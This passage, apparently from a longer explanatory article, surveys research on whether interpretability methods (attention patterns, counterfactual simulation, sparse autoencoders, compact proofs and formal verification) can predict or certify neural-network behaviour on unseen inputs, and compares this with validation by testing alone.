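In one comparison, a model's training settings gave even better predictions than its attention heads. Li and colleagues measured this by AUC-ROC, which here is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule than to a randomly chosen model that does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On randomly chosen test models, predictions from the attention heads scored 0.85, and predictions from the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay scored 0.95. On models whose combination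 of depth and weight decay was absent from the data used to fit the predictions, the scores fell to 0.73 for the attention heads and 0.54 for the training settings. Attention was therefore useful for predicting the behaviour of unfamiliar kinds of model, but less so than for familiar ones.

### Heads that predict a rule without producing it

Li and colleagues tested whether a head that tracks violations helps the model apply the nesting rule. They used ablation, which means disabling part of a model to see what depends on it. They made every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions and measured accuracy again.

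The result depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to violations. When models had heads that behaved this way on the new strings, ablating those heads made the models follow the nesting rule less often, as expected. Sign-matching heads give more weight to violations only if the string ends with more closing than opening brackets, and otherwise give more weight to the other positions. When models had heads that behaved this way on the new strings, ablating them made the models follow the nesting rule more often, so these heads had been suppressing the rule even though their presence predicted that models would follow it. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing each head's attention with its average, produced the same pattern.

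Heads did not always keep their type on the new data. Every new string ends with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a sign-matching head should give less weight to violations on all of them. But 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently gave more weight to violations on the new ones. When Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as an auditor would have to, ablating heads of either type tended to reduce accuracy on the new strings. The suppression appeared only when they classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings.

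Ablation on familiar data did little to predict any of this. It reduced accuracy on that data by only 0.6% on average, and the correlation between its effects on familiar and new strings was only 0.24. An auditor who ran the experiment only on familiar strings might conclude that attention patterns hardly matter to these models, although they strongly affect answers on new strings. Li and colleagues suggest that a model may have several circuits that can do the same job on familiar data, and that some of the backups become unreliable after a shift.

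The presence of an attention head may predict that a model follows a rule even if the head doesn't cause that behaviour, because training that leads to the rule also tends to produce the head. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to painkiller response, although the hair does not cause the response. They suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on new data.

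They repeated the study with 79 larger models, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into questions. In every training sentence, the first auxiliary verb was also the main one, so a model could learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main one to the front. The two rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

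In this study, a model was predicted to move the main auxiliary if a head in its first three layers gave that word more than 20% of its attention in most familiar sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly moved the main auxiliary in new sentences. The head is a weaker predictor than the 76% suggests, because the published figures imply that 53 of all 79 models (67%) did so, including 8 of the 20 without the head. Ablating the heads changed behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point.

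These predictions also relied on advantages that most auditors don't have. Li and colleagues knew the two candidate rules in advance and could train hundreds of models to find out which patterns went with which rule. An auditor usually has one model and no list of the rules it might have learnt. Li and colleagues also expect the method to be harder to apply to larger models, where each head matters less.

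### Checking the mechanism on each new input

Another approach checks whether a mechanism is at work on each new input, rather than assuming that it persists. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used this approach to predict whether a language model's answers were right. Their main experiments used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. For each task, they changed the prompts in two ways that made the model less accurate but did not change the rule for finding the right answer.

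| Task | Changes to the prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the name that appears only once in a story | Chinese names; new wording | 98% | 83%; 71% |
| Say whether a price is between two limits | Different currency symbol; typing errors | 96% | 91%; 80% |
| Name the country a city is in | Different language; different worked examples | 90% | 86%; 78% |
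| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Different option labels; an added misleading option | 65% | 60%; 55% |
| Follow an instruction to hide knowledge of Harry Potter | Longer passages; new wording | 97% | 96%; 92% |

Huang and colleagues start with a simple description of how the model solves a task, usually taken from earlier research. In the description for the task with names, the model computes whether the name that appears only once came first or second, then outputs the name in that position. The intermediate result, "first" or "second", is a variable V.

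They then look for the part of the model's internal state that holds V. A method called distributed alignment search takes two inputs that the model answers correctly, copies part of the internal state from one to the other, and checks whether the answer changes as the description predicts. It adjusts which directions in the internal state it copies until the swaps work as often as possible. In symbols, if r_base and r_src are the internal states for the two inputs and the rows of Q are the chosen directions, the state after the swap is

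r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_src

The first term leaves everything outside the chosen directions unchanged, and the second adds the other input's value of V. Huang and colleagues trained this search on 10,000 pairs of familiar inputs.

To predict whether the model has answered a new input x correctly, they use a method called counterfactual simulation:

1. Run the model on x, and record its answer and the part of its internal state that should hold V.
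2. Choose k familiar inputs, b_1 to b_k, that the model answered correctly.
3. Run the model on each of them, replacing its own value of V with the one recorded from x.
4. Count how often the model gives the answer that the description predicts after the swap.

Written as a formula, the score is

score(x) = (1/k) · Σ_i 1(y_i = y*_i)

where y_i is the model's answer for b_i after the swap, y*_i is the answer that the description predicts, and the function 1 equals one if they match and zero otherwise. A high score suggests that the model computed V for the new input in the usual way.

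Suppose the new story mentions Li Bai and then Du Fu, and the model answers "Li Bai". The recorded state should then hold "first". The researchers insert this state into a familiar story that mentions Anna and then Tom, where the right answer is "Tom". The model should switch to "Anna". If it switches to the first name in 18 of 20 familiar stories, the score is 0.9. If the inserted state leaves the answers unchanged or produces other names, the model probably reached "Li Bai" in some other way, and Huang and colleagues treat that answer as less trustworthy.

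Averaging over many familiar inputs separates V from everything else in the model's state, which Huang and colleagues call the background, B:

P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)]

The score therefore estimates how strongly V determines the answer Y, whatever else is in the input.

### How well the check predicted errors

Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with two common kinds of prediction. One uses the model's confidence, measured by the probability it assigns to its own output. The other uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to tell right answers from wrong ones from the model's internal state. In this study, AUC-ROC is the probability that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one.

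Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten tests on the changed prompts. Huang and colleagues report that it improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, but they do not say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. When the currency symbol was changed, it scored 0.856 and the best confidence measure scored 0.631. When the names were changed to Chinese ones, the scores were 0.997 and 0.767.

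In the task with cities, the prompt included two worked examples, and Huang and colleagues took both from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and AUC-ROC was 0.90 for confidence and 0.93 for counterfactual simulation. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and confidence scored only 0.69, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93. (Confidence does somewhat better with another setting, but follows the same pattern.)

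Many parts of the model's internal state predicted right answers on familiar prompts, but few still did after the prompts changed. Most of those that did were parts that affect the model's answer. A probe trained only on familiar data cannot distinguish these parts from the rest, so knowing the mechanism helped in choosing which parts to examine.

This advantage depended on knowing the task's rule in advance. The researchers could write down the full rule for names and prices, but they had only part of the mechanism for cities, exam questions and Harry Potter. For exam questions, the description covers how the model selects an option but not how it works out the answer. On familiar exam questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below confidence at 0.810. For every task, people also had to first identify an intermediate result, such as a position, a comparison of prices,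 a country or a decision to refuse. The version of the score given above also needed rules for recognising the answer in the model's output.

Huang and colleagues chose only changes that left the task's rule intact, so the experiments test whether the mechanism persists, not whether it remains valid. The check may also miss some errors in which the mechanism operates but gives the wrong result. If the expected value of V comes from the model's own answer, and the model wrongly computes "second" and answers accordingly, the swaps can all succeed.

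The tests on larger models were limited. Huang and colleagues ran counterfactual simulation on a 13-billion-parameter model, but only for familiar questions about cities, where it scored 0.877. They did not run it on the 70-billion-parameter version because of the computing required.

### Does a successful swap reveal the mechanism?

The check can be no more reliable than the search that locates V, and researchers disagree about what a successful swap shows. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a swap can work by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. For example, suppose a toy network copies its input x to its output. One internal unit holds x but has no effect on the output, another could affect the output but is always zero, and a third holds x and passes it on. If a researcher swaps the sum of the first two units between two inputs, the always-zero unit becomes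 active and the output changes to the other input's value. The swap succeeds completely, although the original network used only the third unit.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion". They show that even the third unit, which does carry the signal, would count as an illusion under Makelov and colleagues' definition. In their view, such cases are ordinary facts about how networks represent information. Three of the researchers also worked on Huang and colleagues' study, so they have a stake in the method. Even so, they claim only that if every swap gives the predicted answer, the description is a faithful explanation of the network "under the set of interventions we perform". This claim doesn't cover swaps between inputs that nobody has tried.

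### Features that depend on the data used to find them

For large models, researchers often don't have a rule to start from, so they look for meaningful features automatically. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the internal states of the model under study. It rewrites each state as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero, and reconstructs the original state from that list. Researchers then try to interpret each number as a feature, such as the presence of a particular concept.

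The features researchers find in a model depend on the text it was processing when they collected its internal states. Kissane and colleagues (2024) used chat-formatted text to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalise when the same model processed ordinary web text. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) discuss this case in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, and also cite evidence that these features can help find simple shortcuts in corrupted data but often fail on data from a different distribution.

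Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can also learn different features if only their random starting values differ, according to a finding by Paulo and Belrose cited in *Position*, a paper by Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) on what a science of AI would require. An auditor who finds no feature for a shortcut may therefore have used the wrong text or unlucky starting values.

Even a stable feature can have more than one interpretation. Lee and colleagues imagine a system that translates English into Spanish and must choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man, every man is a doctor, and one neuron makes the system choose the masculine form. The neuron may respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. Both interpretations fit every familiar sentence, just as both bracket rules fitted every training string, but a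 sentence about a man who is not a doctor would distinguish them.

### Prediction as the test of an explanation

Lee and colleagues conclude that an explanation should predict how a model will behave in untested conditions, be falsifiable by experiment, and be reproducible. They rate four common families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and attention patterns, and find that none meets all three standards. They rate attention patterns as failing all three. The rating on prediction seems too harsh, since Li and colleagues used attention patterns to predict which rule a model would follow.

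Biderman and colleagues also want researchers to make predictions before they see the results. Their example is Darwin, who examined an orchid with a nectar spur almost 30 centimetres long and predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue that long. Others found the moth more than four decades later. Biderman and colleagues mainly want to predict what training will produce, but their argument applies to new inputs too. They say successful predictions are necessary for a good theory but not sufficient, because someone can predict a property by fitting a curve to past results without knowing what causes it.

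Li and colleagues require only that an explanation predict behaviour, whether or not it describes the true mechanism. The difference matters to an auditor when conditions change again, because a past correlation alone gives little reason to expect the same pattern under a new training method. Li and colleagues' own results illustrate this risk, since the heads' AUC-ROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 for unfamiliar training settings.

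An auditor could apply this standard by writing down what a proposed mechanism implies for inputs on which rival explanations disagree, then running the model on those inputs. For the bracket models, one such input is `())(()`. But the auditor would first have to think of the rival explanations, and someone considering only the counting and nesting rules would not have predicted that 18 models relied on the first symbol.

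### Why the results are compatible

Friedman and colleagues found that explanations that fitted familiar data failed on new data, whereas Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used familiar data to predict behaviour on new data with some success. The results differ because the groups used explanations differently. Friedman and colleagues ran a simplified model in place of the original, so any detail it lacked could cause an error. Li and colleagues needed only a pattern that tended to accompany a certain rule, and they measured how often it did. Huang and colleagues tested each new input for signs of the mechanism, so they could treat a mechanism that stopped working as a warning.

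The studies also appear to conflict over whether good predictors cause the behaviour they predict. In Huang and colleagues' study, the best predictors were the parts of the model that affect its answers, but in Li and colleagues' study, some good predictors suppressed the behaviour they predicted or had no effect on it. The studies compared different things. Li and colleagues compared many models, which had developed different heads, so a head could reveal something about a model's training even if it didn't help produce the behaviour. Huang and colleagues compared many inputs to one model. Every input passes through the same heads, so right answers can be distinguished from wrong ones by whether the relevant computation succeeded on that input, but not by whether a head is present.

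### Why a better forecast is not a bound

A certificate must limit the model's error on every distribution in a stated set S. That error can be high even when a prediction of the model's behaviour is accurate. Li and colleagues counted a model as following the nesting rule if it did so on more than half of the new strings, so a model could behave as predicted and still get almost half of them wrong.

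AUC-ROC does not provide a limit either, because it measures only how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Huang and colleagues tested their method on sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, whatever the model's real error rate. Suppose an operator withholds every low-scoring answer, which removes 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. If 5% of the model's answers are wrong, about 1.2% of those that remain are wrong. If a shift raises the error rate to 28%, as in the test with cities in Suriname, about 8% of the remaining answers are wrong, even though the score separates right answers from wrong ones just as well.

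The score may also get worse after a shift. If it removed only 40% of the wrong answers in the second case, about 21% of the remaining answers would be wrong. To rule this out, the operator would need a limit, for each distribution in S, on how much the score can deteriorate. Huang and colleagues measured its performance after ten changes. Their results give evidence about similar prompts but no limit for others. Someone with enough labelled data from a new distribution to measure the score's performance there could also use that data to estimate the model's error without looking inside the model.

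## When can inspection be turned into a proof about unseen inputs?

An auditor who knows exactly what a model computes can sometimes prove how it will behave on every input in a set, including inputs nobody has collected. Faithfulness and persistence then follow from the calculation instead of being assumed. The proof requires a precisely defined set of inputs, a property to check on that set, and a model simple enough for the calculation to finish.

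If a model is right on every input in a set C, its error is zero under every distribution that puts all its probability on C. For example, fog could become 200 times as common without weakening this guarantee, as long as every foggy photograph the model receives is in C.

### Models simple enough to read whole

An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a medical score that adds up a few points, is its own explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for such models. Wei, Nair and colleagues, in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), trace the argument to the gap between a post-hoc explanation and the model that makes the predictions, which means the model can cause serious harm on an unusual input that looks harmless in the explanation. If an explanation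 matched the model on every input, nobody would need the original model. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for tables whose columns have a clear meaning.

Her case is strongest for such tables. A single pixel of a photograph means little by itself, so a short rule about pixels is hard to find and hard to judge. Even with a table, a reader may overlook something in a readable model. Wei and colleagues examined an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, to predict whether people had high incomes. Anyone could plot the contributions, but the researchers used a calculation that searches the whole model to find an odd dip in the contribution for capital losses between about $1,600 and $1,760. People who report such losses usually have high incomes, so the dip may be an accident of training.

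### The largest gap from a trusted model

The calculation compares the model f with a reference model f₀ that experts already consider safe, and finds the input on which the two differ most:

maximum deviation = max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C

Here D measures the difference between two outputs, and C is the certification set. Wei and colleagues want C to contain every input the model could conceivably receive, even very unlikely ones such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. C can also extend beyond the training data, for example to women when the model was trained only on data from men. The reference might be an established credit score, a decision tree that engineers have checked, or an earlier version of the model with a long record of use.

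Suppose the two models are

f(x) = 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂ and f₀(x) = 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂

The two models' outputs differ by 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂. If both features lie between 0 and 10, the largest gap is 1, reached when one feature is 10 and the other is 0. If x₁ can reach 50, the largest gap is 5, at x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0. A certificate that the gap is at most 1 therefore does not cover an input with x₁ = 50, even though neither model has changed.

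The calculation is easy because each feature contributes separately. When the features can vary independently, maximizing each contribution maximizes the sum. With 20 features that take 10 values each, this requires checking 200 contributions instead of 10²⁰ combinations. Decision trees are also easy to compare, because a tree divides the inputs into regions, called leaves, and gives the same output throughout each leaf. If f has 20 leaves and f₀ has 10, at most 200 pairs of leaves can overlap, and comparing the two outputs for each overlapping pair covers every input.

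A random forest averages many trees, so there can be too many overlapping combinations to list. Wei and colleagues use a search that keeps upper and lower limits on the largest gap between the forest and the reference, and these limits are valid whenever the search stops. On the income data, the upper limit fell as they added trees, so a larger forest did not necessarily deviate more from the reference.

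To turn a limit on the gap into a limit on error, suppose both models give a probability and approve an applicant when it is at least 0.5. If the largest gap is 0.1, they can reach different decisions only when the reference's probability is within 0.1 of the cut-off. For every distribution Q on C,

error(f, Q) ≤ error(f₀, Q) + (probability under Q that f₀ is within 0.1 of the cut-off)

The new model's certificate thus depends on how good the reference is. If the world changes and the reference becomes wrong, a small gap means the new model is probably wrong too.

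A large gap between two models' predictions does not show which model is at fault. In a simplified mortgage example, Wei and colleagues compared an additive model with a reference decision tree. The additive model gave much higher approval probabilities to some applicants whose debt payments exceeded 52% of their income, because it gave great weight to a request for preapproval. An expert might prefer the tree's predictions for these applicants. But the tree also gave everyone in one broad group a probability of 65.2%, while the additive model gave lower probabilities to those with low incomes and heavy debts, so an expert might prefer the additive model there.

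Post-hoc explanations could extend the method to neural networks if someone proved a limit on the gap between the network and its explanation for every input in C. The gap between the network and the reference would then be at most that limit plus the gap between the explanation and the reference. Wei and colleagues knew of no explanation method that provided such a limit. Dhurandhar and colleagues' certified boxes limit the gap between the network and its explanation only with a certain probability and only near one input.

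### How understanding shortens a proof

If a model has a finite number of possible inputs, anyone can prove its accuracy by running it on all of them. This proof requires no understanding of how the model works, but it quickly becomes too long as the number of inputs grows. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether knowing a model's mechanism allows a shorter proof.

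Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, and the models were right on 99.92% of them on average. Each model had one attention head, which gave more weight to larger numbers and copied the numbers it attended to. The weight rose by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, so a number 10 below the largest got about 1/230,000 of the largest number's weight.

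One of the shorter proofs uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. For the sequence 5, 20, 50, 9, the proof checks simpler sequences that keep the largest number (50) and the last number (9) and use at most one other number from the original, such as 5, 5, 50, 9 and 20, 20, 50, 9. If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original, so the proof needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers.

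Even shorter proofs rely on attention increasing with a number's size. Numbers far below the largest get so little weight that these proofs can group them and assume their worst-case effect. The table gives the proved accuracy, averaged over the 151 models, and the approximate number of arithmetic operations.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
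| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the last number's direct effect on the output, with a careful limit on the error | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same simplification with a cruder limit | 2 million | 0.0003% |

All these statements are true of the same models, but the last is useless because its proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of everything it leaves unexplained. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation in which the unexplained parts take whatever values do the most harm. Among some proofs of about the same length, the proved accuracy was higher for models that fitted the simplified account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade how accurate and simple an explanation is.

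The proved accuracy is an average over all sequences with equal weight, so it does not by itself guarantee accuracy under a distribution shift. A lower bound of 95.31% allows errors on about 790,000 sequences, and a new distribution could contain only those. But the proof also shows that the model is correct on particular sequences, so for any distribution Q, the model's error is at most the probability under Q of the remaining sequences. Gross and colleagues report that their method extends easily to other distributions.

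### The unexplained remainder

These transformers had only about 8,300 parameters each, and the method becomes much harder to use as models grow. Suppose one part of a model adds 5 to a score for some inputs and subtracts 5 for others, while a second part always does the opposite, so their total effect is zero. A proof that treats the two parts separately has to allow for both subtracting 5 at once, which would be an error of 10. Ruling this out requires knowing why the two effects cancel.

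Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified three of a model's matrices separately. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof no longer guaranteed anything. They suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why small errors don't build up.

Depth adds to the difficulty. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes a general recipe for proofs, which would remove the need to write one by hand for every model and task. It starts from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes all of a model's layers with one list of features. If ε_l is the limit on the description's error after layer l, then

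ε_l ≤ K_l · ε_(l−1) + t_l

where K_l is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and t_l is the new error that arises in the layer. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.01 of its own, the limit is 0.15 after four layers and more than 10 after ten.

Much of the new error comes from multiple features acting on the same unit. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature at each unit accounted for 30% of the total on average. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%. The resulting limits were informative for single layers of one type but not for the whole model, so in 2026 the method worked for full models only in principle.

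### Proofs that start from a required property

Formal verification starts from a user's description of a set of inputs and an unsafe kind of output, rather than from an explanation. A program then decides whether any input in the set leads to an unsafe output (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*). A common requirement is that an image's label stays the same when every pixel may change slightly.

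Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

The user wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation gives an upper limit of 2 for y, which is too high to prove the property. The verifier then splits the problem by the sign of x. When x is negative or zero, h₁ is 0, and when x is positive, h₂ is 0. In both cases y is at most 1, so the property holds for every input. In a larger network, the number of cases can double with each unit that needs splitting, so 20 such units can produce more than a million cases.

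*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest between seven verifiers. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, because an unsound verifier is worse than no verifier. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines quickly computed limits with splitting, as in the example. One benchmark uses VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters.

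The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how much its inputs may vary as well as on its size. Verifiers can handle large networks when the inputs may vary only slightly, but the task gets harder as the allowed variation grows. Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that most tests let each feature change by no more than a tenth of its scaled range. A typical certificate of this kind shows that a small disturbance can't change the model's answer for one input. It doesn't show that the answer was right, unless someone has supplied the label, or that the model will recognise another example of the same class.

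### Explanations with a guarantee

Verifiers can also make explanations rigorous. A logic-based explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the model's answer, whatever values the other features take within their allowed ranges. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a high income and either no debts or a guarantor. For an applicant with all three, "high income and no debts" is such an explanation, because the bank would approve them even without the guarantor. "High income" alone is not, because the bank rejects high earners who have debts and no guarantor.

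A program can find an explanation of this kind by starting with all the features fixed and freeing them one at a time. After each step, a verifier looks for an input that matches the features still fixed but gets a different answer. If it finds one, the program fixes the feature it just freed again.

This would address the copyright tag directly. If the pixels that show a cat guarantee the answer "cat" whatever the rest of the picture contains, no tag in the corner can change the answer to "horse", even if the auditor has never seen a tag. An attribution doesn't guarantee this. But the guarantee applies only to pictures with exactly those pixels, or pixels within a stated tolerance of them, so a picture of a different cat needs its own proof. Each step also requires a call to the verifier, so for neural networks the method is at least as limited as verification. Researchers have computed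 such explanations for decision trees, random forests and neural networks used in verification benchmarks.

Hadad and colleagues apply the same idea to circuits, small parts of a network that researchers believe are responsible for a behaviour. Researchers usually check that a circuit gives nearly the same outputs as the full network on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead require this for every input z in a region Z:

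‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

where f_C is the circuit, f_G is the full network and δ is the tolerance. They join the two into a single network with a shared input, so that an ordinary verifier can limit the difference between their outputs. The program removes one component at a time and keeps the removal only if the requirement still holds. The table compares the circuits it found using samples with those it found using proofs.

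| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average size, sampled and proved | Average time, sampled and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.2 s and 50 min |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.3 s and 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.1 s and 17 min |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 s and 3 min |

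All the proved circuits held throughout their regions, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled circuits. Most of the sampled circuits failed, even though the regions were small. Friedman and colleagues found the same problem with simplified models, but here it appears without any change of dataset. The proofs took minutes even on networks far smaller than those in current products.

Researchers have so far proved much narrower statements about language models, which can have hundreds of millions of parameters or more. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Earlier researchers had labelled both heads as detectors of repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested whether each head's main target of attention stayed the same when the numbers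 that represent the words changed slightly. For changes of up to 0.0005, they could certify that it did for one head on all 60 test sentences, and for the other on only one sentence. Inspecting attention on the original sentences would not have revealed how fragile the second head was.

According to Zhang and colleagues' calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the certified regions contain no other sentence. Their results for deeper layers, including some for a model with 355 million parameters, also rely on an error term that they estimated from samples and enlarged by a safety factor. These deeper-layer results are good evidence, but weaker than a complete proof.

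### What if nobody can describe the inputs?

All these methods need a formal description of the inputs. This is easy to give for a table with a range for each column, but nobody has an equation that separates photographs of pedestrians from all other arrangements of pixels, or a list of every conversation a customer might start. In such cases, a verifier could prove a property for a set that leaves out the inputs that matter. This is a serious objection to claims about open-ended use, and it has been only partly resolved.

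One reply is to build the set from data by drawing a box around each known example and combining the boxes. Wei and colleagues point out that the boxes need not be small, but a box of any size is a poor match for the inputs people care about. A small box leaves out a foggy version of the same photograph, and a box large enough to include it also admits meaningless noise, on which the model may fail without practical consequence. Tables have the same problem. In the income data, giving each variable its own independent range allows a husband whose recorded sex is female, which is impossible if husbands are defined as male. Including impossible inputs can overstate the largest gap, but it does not make the certificate unsafe.

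For text, researchers can use lists of synonyms to define the inputs a proof should cover. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) form the smallest convex region that contains the numerical representations of a word and its synonyms. Combining these regions covers every choice of synonyms without listing the sentences, which would number almost ten million for a ten-word sentence with five options per word.

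They use this description to study sparse autoencoders and similar networks that stand in for parts of a language model. Such a network can be unstable even under small changes of wording. Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. In the worst layer of each model, the overlap (the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either) fell to between 0.27 and 0.70. Some of this instability comes from the language model itself, since the same kind of change altered its predicted next word in 21% of cases.

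Ladner and Althoff then proved limits on how far the stand-in could differ from the part of GPT-2 it replaced. Retraining one autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the proved limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to remain among the strongest. The verifiers could not follow the set of sentences through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built a separate set at each layer from observed internal states. The proofs therefore cover individual layers, not the path from a sentence to the model's answer.

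Synonym sets taken from a dictionary may include a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, and they don't cover a customer who makes the same request in an entirely new way. The convex regions also contain points that correspond to no word. A proof for the whole region still holds for the real words in it, but if the proof fails, the cause may be a point that no text can produce.

Another option is to choose systems whose inputs already have a formal description. For example, a network that controls a car's speed might receive only that speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead. A verifier can combine the network with equations for the car's motion and check that the distance stays safe over a stated period. Kaulen and colleagues list this task among the uses of one competing tool. The proof assumes that the measurements are correct. If another network estimates the distance from camera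 images, the problem of formally describing images remains.

Wei and colleagues suggest a similar restriction for tasks that have no general reference model. Nobody can write down complete rules for driving, but one rule is that the car should stop or turn when there is an obstacle ahead. An auditor could compare the model with that rule in selected situations. The certificate would cover only those situations, so its value would depend on whether the auditor had chosen the ones that cause accidents.

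Even a narrow set is useful in practice if software can check whether an input belongs to it. In the two-feature example, the system can check that both features lie between 0 and 10 and pass any other case to a person. To check whether a photograph was taken in ordinary weather, the operator would need a second model, which could also fail under distribution shift.

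## Would testing without explanations do better?

When nobody can describe a model's inputs precisely enough for a proof, an operator can still test the model on real cases and count its errors. Some critics of explainable AI think a good test record justifies trust by itself, and that explanations add little or mislead the people who use them.

Advocates of testing without explanations take their best examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took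 high doses of two vitamin supplements developed cancer and died at higher rates than the control group.

Preferring explainable models can also reduce accuracy. Suppose a readable model detects 900 of 1,000 cancers and an opaque one detects 940, with the same number of false alarms. A hospital that insists on the readable model will miss 40 more cancers, so it needs evidence that readability brings patients a larger benefit.

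### The case for a tested record

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of this view called computational reliabilism. They hold that people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In one of their examples, a system calculates chemotherapy doses, and medical staff can be justified in trusting a dose without understanding the calculation, as long as they have good evidence that the system is reliable.

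Durán and Jongsma take four sources of such evidence from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can compare outputs with known solutions and experimental data. They can check whether a result reflects the core of the model or only a poor simplification. They can look at how well similar methods have worked, and they can ask experts to judge the results.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations lead to a regress. Suppose a program P produces heat maps for an opaque model A. A doctor who relies on a heat map needs a reason to believe that it describes A, but P may be as opaque as A. Explaining P with another program raises the same problem for that program.

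Common attribution methods can misrepresent the model they explain, which supports this argument, but people can stop the regress without explaining P. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed their heat maps by pasting the copyright tag onto a picture of a car, which changed the model's answer. A short decision tree doesn't need a program like P. Durán and Jongsma count transparency as a further sign of reliability and call it necessary but not sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism doesn't require it.

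*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) objects mainly to using explanations for decisions about individual patients, and recommends thorough validation instead. The objection, as summarised in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), is that users often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. If a heat map highlights a kidney, for example, a doctor may assume that the model has recognised a kidney, when it may have responded to something else in the same place.

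According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, also recommends using explanations to audit systems for flaws and biases. Both sides therefore agree that explanations can help expose a bad model, but they disagree about how much explanations add to the case for a model that has tested well.

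### Why a record needs a reason

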